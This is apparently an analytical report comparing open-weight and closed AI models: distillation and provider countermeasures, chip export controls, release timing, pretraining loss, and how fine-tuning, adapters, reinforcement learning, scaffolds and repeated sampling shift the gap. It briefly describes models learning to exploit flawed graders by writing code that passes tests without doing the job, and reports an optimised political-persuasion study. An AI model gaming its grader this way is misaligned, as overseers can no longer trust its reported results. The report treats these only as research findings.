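DeepSeek has denied part of this. During the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers wrote that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text. Their reply covers only R1 and doesn't address what Anthropic alleged five months after the paper was published.

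Anthropic's numbers allow a rough estimate of what distillation could contribute. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But 32 billion tokens is a lot of material for post-training. DeepSeek's share would be about 300 million tokens, which is far less significant.

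OpenAI and Anthropic became much stricter in September 2026, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which relays The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Chinese researchers described two measures in the newest GPT-6 and Claude Fable models. One is a statistical fingerprint in the text. Such fingerprints usually work by slightly favouring some word choices, which a reader won't notice but a program can detect in a large sample. A student model trained on that text may reproduce the pattern. The other is to give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. This is harder to evade than a ban because the customer may not know it has happened, but it could also harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects.

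### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

DeepSeek's researchers seem to think that distillation matters a good deal. Parekh reports that in internal discussions in October, they estimated that the gap between the best US and Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible, an increase of three to six months. This is a guess that reached the public third-hand, but the researchers know how a Chinese laboratory trains its models and had no obvious reason to exaggerate to one another.

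Lambert doubts that distillation is the major factor. Z.ai described GLM-5.3 as the same base model as GLM-5.2 with far more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a score, so a developer needs the tasks, the scoring programs and the machinery to run them in huge numbers, none of which it can get by copying a teacher model's answers.

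Lambert's argument is persuasive for the later stages of training, but it relies on Z.ai's own description. A closed model could have written some of the tasks, or provided the examples the student trained on before reinforcement learning. The delay to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, also counts against Lambert's view. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed the delay partly to the new blocks on distillation and partly to new US restrictions on computing, so the delay does not show how much each one matters.

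### Release delays and unreleased models

Lambert thinks the largest cause may be timing. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer finish equally good models on the same day, and the closed developer releases its model after 100 days and the open-weight developer after ten. The public will see the open-weight model 90 days earlier, although neither developer is ahead. In the meantime, the open-weight developer can keep training.

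The public lag therefore depends partly on choices that closed developers can reverse. If they tested for less time, the gap would widen at once, even if neither side could build anything new. Longer testing would make open-weight models appear to catch up.

Outsiders can rarely see how large this hidden lead is. OpenAI gave a glimpse in November 2026, when it published test results for its base models, including an unreleased one. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the unreleased model was a clear step ahead of GPT-6.2. Chinese developers may have hidden models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

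A hidden lead can grow if developers use their best internal models to build the next ones. But Lambert points out that if that process needs data from real users, companies that release quickly could have an advantage because they will get the data sooner.

### Computing power and export controls

The difference in computing power is large and unusually well documented. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electrical power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an Nvidia H100, a common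 unit of comparison, so the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the Chinese site in early 2028.

China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to grow quickly by 2028, but by then the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China made that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

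Until recently, Chinese developers avoided much of this problem by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an estimate that this rented capacity equaled one million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site, and a forecast that it would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came before the US Commerce Department closed the route. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one. Nvidia had stopped all sales to China two days before the rule took effect. Alibaba warned that the rules could affect its data centre plans abroad, as Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

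Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model, is especially exposed to US chip curbs. The vast majority of its Nvidia capacity was outside China, Parekh reports, and it has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

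If the interval between leading open-weight models doubled from 100 days to 200 but the lag on release day stayed the same, the average lag over a release cycle would rise only from 114 days to 164. The larger risk for open-weight developers is that the lag on release day would grow too, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models.

Companies outside China do not face these limits. If Chinese developers slowed down, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta or Mistral could take the lead among open-weight models. But in early December, Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap would probably widen before it stabilised.

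### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining uses a lot of computing power, so closed developers could pull ahead at this stage. A common measure of progress is loss, the average of −log p over text the model has never seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. In a note for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. During that time, anyone trying to match OpenAI's pretraining had a nearly stationary target, which may be one reason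 open-weight models did so well.

gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated. If so, the steep fall is a one-time recovery and should slow down. Part of the fall may also be a measurement error, because the test text was short and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

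Even a lasting improvement in loss would not translate directly into a wider gap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as their size suggests, post-training produced a gain almost three times the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss figures, also notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

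Broad capability indices have not shown the same sudden change as OpenAI's loss. To explain this, METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). No one outside OpenAI can place open-weight models on its loss curve, because the test text is private. It is therefore unclear whether the best open-weight developers have fallen behind in pretraining, though Lambert calls Kimi K3 a pretraining masterpiece.

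### Developers that stop releasing weights

The gap would also widen if open-weight developers withheld the weights of their best models. They have a commercial reason to do so, because once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the model without paying to train it. Some developers now use licences to claim a share of that revenue. According to Lambert, companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open, and MiniMax M3 has a similar threshold.

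Others have withheld the weights altogether. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has offered its largest ones, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, and later published Muse Spark Open. It could change course again, so the open-weight frontier depends on company decisions that are hard to predict from technical trends.

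Chinese developers may not be free to decide whether to release their models' weights. In mid-2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was a ban on public release. On October 16, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through a developer's service. Foreigners could still pay to use a restricted Chinese model but might not be able to download it. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) describes the draft as a sign that China may be shifting away from its long support for open weights.

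US chip controls could push Chinese companies in the opposite direction, because a developer that cannot rent enough chips to serve its own customers has more reason to let other companies host its models. Moonshot AI had already run short of capacity before the new rule.

### Rival forecasts

Some forecasters mean the gap between open-weight and closed models, while others mean the gap between China and the United States. If a Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the first gap would widen and the second would stay the same.

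RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match US models that year while the United States kept its advantage in chips. The United States did keep that advantage, but Chinese models came close to US models without matching them. In June 2026 Sacks put the US lead over China at six to nine months. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) had suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag of open-weight models. Both did increase, but most broad measures of the lag have shown no clear rise.

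| Forecast | Held or raised by | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era | Cloutier and colleagues | They match the first closed model of the next era within about three months |
| Chinese models stay close while US laboratories are slow to release | Lambert | The lag holds steady despite the blocks on distillation, and grows if US laboratories release sooner |
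| Chinese models fall nine months behind without distillation | DeepSeek researchers, as Parekh reports | Models trained on data collected after September 2026 are about nine months behind on private tests |
| Moonshot AI's releases take twice as long without foreign chips | Moonshot AI, as The Business Times reports | No major successor to Kimi K3 appears before mid-2027 |
| Rising costs and secrecy lengthen the lag | Withers | The lag grows even for open-weight developers with plenty of chips |
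| China's best models are no longer downloadable | CNAS, as a possibility | Beijing adopts the draft controls, and new flagship models appear only as services |

The convergence forecast is the most fragile, because it extends a trend of three points into a period when Chinese developers have lost much of their access to both chips and closed models' outputs. The forecasts of a wider gap have a clearer mechanism, but no results support them yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after the crackdown on distillation began and before the rule on rented chips, so its short lag is weak evidence that Chinese developers can manage without distillation or rented chips. Models released in early 2027 may also have been trained mostly before these restrictions. Releases in the second half of 2027 should be more informative, although the two restrictions arrived so close together that it will be hard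 to tell which caused any slowdown.

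## How adaptation raises a downloaded model's performance

The lags measured so far are for models as their developers released them. Users can then improve a model's performance on a particular task by changing its weights or the system around it. Fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning change the weights, so they require a downloaded model or a provider willing to do the training. Retrieval, scaffolds and repeated sampling don't change the weights, so they work on closed models too.

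### Supervised fine-tuning

The user supplies examples of a task with the right answers, such as contracts paired with good summaries. Training then works as in distillation, except that the answers can come from people or existing records instead of another model. Google Cloud, which sells this kind of training for some Gemini models, lists classification, summarisation, extracting answers from a text, and chat as suitable tasks. The model usually has most of the ability needed for such tasks already and has to learn which labels or format the user wants.

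Good training examples take time to collect, and training a large model takes a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores each weight, the direction in which to change it, and running averages of past changes. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so it would need about 12 terabytes, or the memory of some 150 data-centre processors with 80 GB each.

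Fine-tuning fails when the examples contain errors, because the model learns those too, or when there are so few examples that the model memorises them. It can also damage abilities that the examples don't cover.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning much cheaper. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the program freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns, and A with r rows and n columns. The adapted model uses

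W′ = W + BA

For an m × n matrix, a rank-r adapter reduces the number of trained parameters from mn to r(m + n). For example, GLM-5.2 has matrices measuring 12,288 by 6,144, according to the layer sizes in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Fully fine-tuning one such matrix changes 75,497,472 parameters. An adapter with r = 16 trains 16 × (12,288 + 6,144) = 294,912 parameters, 256 times fewer.

The frozen weights still have to be in memory during training. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 380 GB when compressed to half a byte each. That is still far more memory than a home computer has, so people with little equipment usually adapt much smaller models.

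An adapter of rank r can change each weight matrix in at most r independent directions. That is often enough for a narrow task or a style of answer, but it may be too little for a large body of new knowledge. A larger r allows changes in more directions, but the number of parameters to train grows in proportion.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For reinforcement learning, the user supplies tasks and a grader, usually a program, that scores the model's attempts. In a simple version, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a weight equal to its score minus the average score for that task. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the two passes, which each have a weight of 0.75, and discourages the six failures, which each have a weight of −0.25.

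If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, warns that the method cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate. Very low rates are nearly as bad, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time.

OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, far fewer than most other training needs. Building a good grader and running all the attempts require more resources, and each attempt can take hours if the task is to write a whole program. The method works badly when experts disagree about the right answer or a lucky guess can earn a high score. A flawed grader is worse, because the model can learn to exploit it, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job.

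AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a paid service that trains open-weight models without the customer managing any hardware. The largest of the 12 added models is gpt-oss-120b, which is less than a sixth the size of GLM-5.2.

### Retrieval and scaffolds

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. The user pays for the search system and for longer inputs, but can update the information by replacing a document. Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage or finds an outdated one, or if the model cannot use the passages it receives.

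The cybersecurity test CyberGym gives an idea of how much information alone can help a model. The model has to write an input that triggers a known software bug. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the IT company Noze, reports that an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.45% of cases when it had the least information about the bug and 17.12% when it had the most. The testers chose that information, so a search system that had to find it would probably help less.

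A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools, split up its work, check results and retry. Building one takes programming effort, and using one increases the computation per task. A model can succeed with one scaffold and fail with another. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small model that had completed only pretraining, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to improve its score on a chosen benchmark. Before the agents trained them, the small models averaged 7.5%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised this to 19.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only to 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's scaffold, so a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another.

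### Repeated sampling

The user can also run the model many times on the same task and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

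Repeated sampling helps only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 0.1% of the time, only 2% are. The checker is much less useful on hard tasks, where repeated sampling would otherwise help most. CyberGym reports an open-ended search for new flaws that produced 759 program crashes. People had to sort through them to confirm nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or one for about every 84 crashes.

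The attempts also have to fail independently, but a model often repeats the same mistake. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but twenty attempts per task will solve only 44% of the tasks, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

### The adaptation argument

Let a closed model score C and an open-weight model score O on some task, and let adaptation add a to the closed model's score and b to the open-weight model's. The score gap becomes

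(C + a) − (O + b) = (C − O) − (b − a)

Adaptation narrows the gap between an open-weight model and a closed one only when the open-weight model gains more from it. It closes the gap only when the difference between the two gains is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose the closed model scores 80 and the open-weight model 70. If adaptation adds 12 points to the open-weight model and 5 to the closed one, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If it adds 12 to both, the gap stays at 10.

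A common error is to compare an adapted open-weight model with an unadapted closed one, which assumes that a is zero. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could place decoy systems in a computer network to catch intruders. Six open-weight models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters did better than four closed models that had no task training. This is good evidence that training helps, because the same six models had done worse before it, but it does not show that open-weight models are as good as closed ones when both get help. The closed models had plenty of room to improve, since none of the untrained models, open or closed, did as well as simply spreading the decoys evenly.

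Comparing O + b with C can answer a different question, whether an adapted open-weight model has reached a fixed level of ability. If the closed model was already dangerous at C, an adapted open-weight model at the same level may be dangerous too, even if the closed model has since improved.

### When the gap narrows

Adaptation is likely to help an open-weight model more than a closed one when the closed model already scores near the top of the scale. A closed model that scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, while an open-weight model at 80 can gain 20. The task itself may impose this limit, as with filling in a form, where a correct answer leaves nothing to improve. Or the limit may come only from the test, in which case harder problems would still separate the models.

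The gap can also narrow because users cannot retrain most leading closed models. OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. In May 2026, it barred organisations new to fine-tuning from starting jobs, and it will stop accepting jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. It offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google still tunes some Gemini models for customers.

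Closed models also improve where providers allow retraining. VentureBeat reported that the company SafetyKit used reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini to raise the model's score on a content moderation task from 86% to 90%, and that another company, Milo, gained 25 points on complex scheduling problems. Companies that publicise such results are probably not typical customers, but retraining clearly improved performance for these two.

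When a provider's filters block a task, the closed model is no use for it, so a weaker open-weight model that does the task adequately is the better choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests.

### When it does not

Adaptation often helps the stronger model more. Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, so a model that already solves a few hard problems can learn from them, while a weaker one learns nothing. The results of Rank and colleagues fit this pattern. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average from 1.5% to 75.9% on a test of calling software functions, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% on competition mathematics.

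Repeated sampling can widen the gap between two models and then close it. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 10% of attempts and an open-weight model in 5%. With one attempt each, the gap is 5 points. With twenty, the closed model reaches 88% and the open-weight model 64%, a gap of 24 points. With a hundred, both exceed 99%. An open-weight model that costs less than half as much per attempt can also match the closed model on the same budget, since about 41 attempts at 5% give the same chance of success as 20 at 10%. These calculations again assume independent attempts and a reliable checker.

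There is no general reason to expect an open-weight model to gain more than a closed one from the same scaffold, although it sometimes does. Tabbit's copy of Z.ai's June 2026 results gives scores under two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 85 to 81 in Terminus-2, but GLM-5.2 led by 82.7 to 78.9 in Claude Code. Users can choose a scaffold for each model, so the fairest comparison uses each model's better score, which puts Claude Opus 4.8 ahead by 2.3 points.

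### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

Z.ai says GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training. The company trained the new model on tasks closer to real engineering, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. It used ten times as many long tasks as before, according to Tabbit's summary of an article in The New Stack.

Writing this many tasks by hand would be very slow, so Z.ai automated much of the process:

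1. AI agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into runnable tasks with many dependent steps.
2. Another agent attempts each task to confirm that a solution exists.
3. For some tasks, software also generates the grader, without access to the reference solution.
4. Z.ai tests the grader on a known solution, on an attempt that does nothing, and on the unsolved task.
5. Records of models' attempts reveal shortcuts that earn a pass without real work, and Z.ai closes them.

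People still do a meaningful part of this work. Z.ai also added tasks about finding software vulnerabilities.

All the scores in the table come from Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3. The last column gives the highest score among the closed US models that Z.ai included.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
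| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (harder successor) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting bugs) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in two hours, of 869) | 29 | 105 | 216 |

If Z.ai's account is accurate, GLM-5.2's pretrained base model had much unused potential. The gains were largest on the harder tests, partly because the easier ones left little room for improvement. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the closed models on CyberGym, but on ExploitGym it still solved fewer than half as many tasks as the best closed model.

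Roughly a quarter of GLM-5.3's apparent 7.2-point gain over GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may come from the scaffold. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, but GLM-5.2's score of 81.0 came from a different scaffold, Terminus-2. Hugging Face also lists a score of 82.7 for GLM-5.2 in an earlier version of Claude Code, which reduces the gain to 5.5 points.

The benchmarks also differ in how they count attempts. CyberGym allows one attempt per task, Terminal-Bench 3.0 averages three, and ExploitBench counts everything the model achieved across three rounds, so its result reflects some repeated sampling. Z.ai's notes on CyberGym omit how much information the model received about each bug, which can change a score fivefold according to Noze's figures. Noze also found that GLM-5.3 was not on CyberGym's public leaderboard four days after the announcement.

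Some outside results support the claim of a large improvement. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional work, rated GLM-5.2 at 1508 and GLM-5.3 at 1769. Under the usual formula for such ratings, GLM-5.3 would win about 82% of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2. KrASIA reported that the software engineering test FrontierSWE ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth. But the gains in programming and hacking may not extend to other work, because GLM-5.3 cannot process images and Lambert thinks it is probably narrower than its closed rivals.

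### What an ordinary user can do

Z.ai's results do not show what someone can achieve with a downloaded model and a rented processor, because Z.ai had specialist staff, a large supply of tasks and graders, and enough hardware to train a 753-billion-parameter model. According to SemiAnalysis, it also more than doubled the speed of its reinforcement learning by improving the software. A well-funded company or government could attempt something similar with the same weights, but most users could not.

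Rank and colleagues' experiment had a budget closer to an ordinary one. Ten hours on an H100 cost at most about $30, plus the cost of running the AI agent. The best agent raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. But showing the untrained models a few worked examples, and dropping the chat format they had not learned, raised their average to 18.1%. About two-thirds of the best agent's improvement was therefore available without any training.

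On single, clearly scored tasks, low-budget training has sometimes beaten the developer's own post-training. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's post-trained version. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent trained for only one test. A user with one narrow task can do the same, so a small budget can be enough.

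Automated post-training is also improving quickly. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%. Z.ai reported 39.8% for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, using its own runs and a modified check for cheating. But developers' own versions still score higher. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 raised one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, to 26.7%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The models trained in all of these experiments had at most four billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how well an agent could retrain a model the size of GLM-5.3.

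Most users do not need to repeat a developer's post-training, because they can download the result. Z.ai's work raised O, which in the formula for the score gap is the open-weight model's score before anyone else adapts it. The term b includes only what users add after downloading. Treating Z.ai's gains as evidence of a large b would count them twice, since the measured lag of open-weight models already includes them.

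## Adapted open models in specialised professional and scientific work

Researchers who fine-tune an open-weight model for a specialised task usually compare it with a closed model that they have only prompted. Studies that adapt both models are rarer, and their results are more mixed.

### Fine-tuned open-weight models against prompted closed ones

The most lopsided result comes from a sorting task. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, gave models two terms from a scientific paper, such as a method and a dataset, and asked which of nine relations held between them, if any. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported relations that are correct) and recall R (the share of true relations that the model finds):

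F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On paper abstracts, a 3-billion-parameter model from the T5 family, fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter, reached an average F1 of 0.741 across the categories. GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, scored 0.238, even with similar worked examples in its prompt. Its score rose to 0.297 when the prompt also included the three relations that a small trained model rated most likely.

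GPT-5 mini's average recall was 64%, but its precision was only 21%. About 90% of the pairs in the data have no relation, so a model that reports relations too readily makes more false reports than true ones. If it found all 1,527 true relations but also reported one for a quarter of the 14,048 unrelated pairs, only 30% of its reports would be correct. Fine-tuning probably helped by teaching the model what the annotators counted as a relation, which is hard to explain in a prompt.

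Learning this did not take a very capable model or much computing power. A model with under a billion parameters, built on SciBERT, which was trained on scientific text, reached 0.674, and training the T5 model took about two hours on one consumer graphics card. The choice of starting model mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.461 with the same training settings.

Fine-tuned models of a similar size also did well in finance. *FinDialogLens* (2026) tested how well models could extract the final price and outcome of each negotiation from traders' chatroom messages. Four fine-tuned open-weight models all beat a prompted GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, got 91.7% of prices and 92.8% of outcomes right, and the models improved little after about 1,000 training examples. But the fine-tuned models ran inside a purpose-built extraction pipeline, and when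 GPT-4o used the same pipeline, they only approached its performance.

Fine-tuning achieved less in *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of how well automatic essay scoring carries over from one marking scheme to another. The best fine-tuned open-weight model had an F1 of 0.431, compared with 0.410 for GPT-5-mini and 0.450 for GPT-5. It gave the correct mark for 47.0% of essays, compared with 49.2% for GPT-5-mini and 53.2% for GPT-5. Training examples may be less useful when the marking scheme changes because part of what the model learned no longer applies.

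Large gains can also reflect a very weak starting point. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), which tests how well models assess suicide risk from Chinese group chats, reports that fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's F1 by 59.4 points out of 100. The model must have scored below 41 before training, and some of the gain may have come simply from learning the risk categories. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between open-weight models and stronger closed models. But the fine-tuned models still did worse when the researchers removed the surrounding conversation, because training cannot supply information that is missing from the input.

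### What an average can hide

In the decoy-placement game from Sayed and colleagues, too, only the open-weight models were fine-tuned. The score is how much more damage an attacker who knows the defence can do than against the best possible defence, so lower is better. Fine-tuning cut Mistral-7B's score from 598 to 217. The best closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 511, and spreading the decoys evenly scored 480. All four closed models came from their developers' cheaper ranges.

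In each test case, one computer leaves the network and the defender has to place the decoys again. When that computer was not on any route an attacker could take, Mistral scored 91 and spreading the decoys evenly scored 497 (lower is better). When it was on such a route, so that the defence had to change, the scores were 433 and 451. Nearly all of Mistral's advantage therefore came from the cases in which little had changed.

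Some of that advantage may come from memorisation, because the researchers split individual cases at random between training and testing instead of keeping all the cases from a network on one side of the split. On average, a model saw about four cases from each network in training, and two departures that leave the attack routes unchanged can have nearly the same solution. A test on entirely new networks would show how much of the skill generalises.

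Games of this size don't require a language model. An exact solver scored 9 in a tenth of a second, while the fine-tuned Mistral took 2.8 seconds and gave an unusable answer in 28% of cases. Sayed and colleagues argue that a language model would be faster on much larger networks, but they tested none with more than 25 computers.

### Studies that trained or steered both sides

*An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) fine-tuned both open-weight and closed models to write software test cases. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini did best, and the fine-tuned Mistral did about as well as the GPT-4.1 models had done before fine-tuning. In the notation of the previous section, O + b was roughly equal to C, but C + a was higher. If the study had fine-tuned only the open-weight models, it would have reported a tie between open-weight and closed models.

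For many users, the tie may soon be the more relevant result, because OpenAI is withdrawing self-service fine-tuning.

The same help can also benefit open-weight models more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far conversations with 19 models changed the political opinions of almost 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. The most successful training-based method worked like this:

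1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o and recorded how much each person's opinion changed.
2. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict from a conversation how much the person's opinion would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

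Repeated sampling with a trained model as the checker raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added an average of 2.32 points across the two open-weight models and 0.63 across the closed models, so the average gap shrank by about 1.7 points. Fine-tuning the open-weight models on successful conversations added 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

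Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models gained less because their extensive post-training makes their replies more alike, which leaves less to choose between. The open-weight models also started at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained them for general conversation themselves instead of using Meta's post-trained versions. Meta's versions might have started higher and gained less.

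This result does not show that an open-weight model caught up on its own, because the checker was a fine-tuned closed model and building it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also had an effect of 11.8 points, well above the improved Llama's. Newer models may behave differently, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticises research in this field for relying on a small set of outdated models.

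### Brain imaging with and without a protocol

Written instructions are a form of help that takes fewer resources, and researchers can give the same ones to every model. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, using the same scaffold and software tools for all of them. Each model attempted every task twice, once with only the goal, the data and a list of required outputs, and once with an added protocol that named the tools, steps and settings.

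| | Without protocol | With protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.949 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.994 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Best open-weight model | 0.658 (Qwen3.5 27B) | 0.845 (Qwen3.5 122B) |
| Score gap | 0.291 | 0.149 |

The protocol halved the score gap, partly because Claude Opus 5.5, which fully solved 55 of the 56 tasks with the protocol, had almost no room to improve. On the log-odds scale that CAISI uses for ability, the gap grew from about 2.3 units to 3.4, although the second figure is imprecise because it depends heavily on a single task. With the protocol, the best open-weight model still lost 15.5% of the available marks, compared with 0.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

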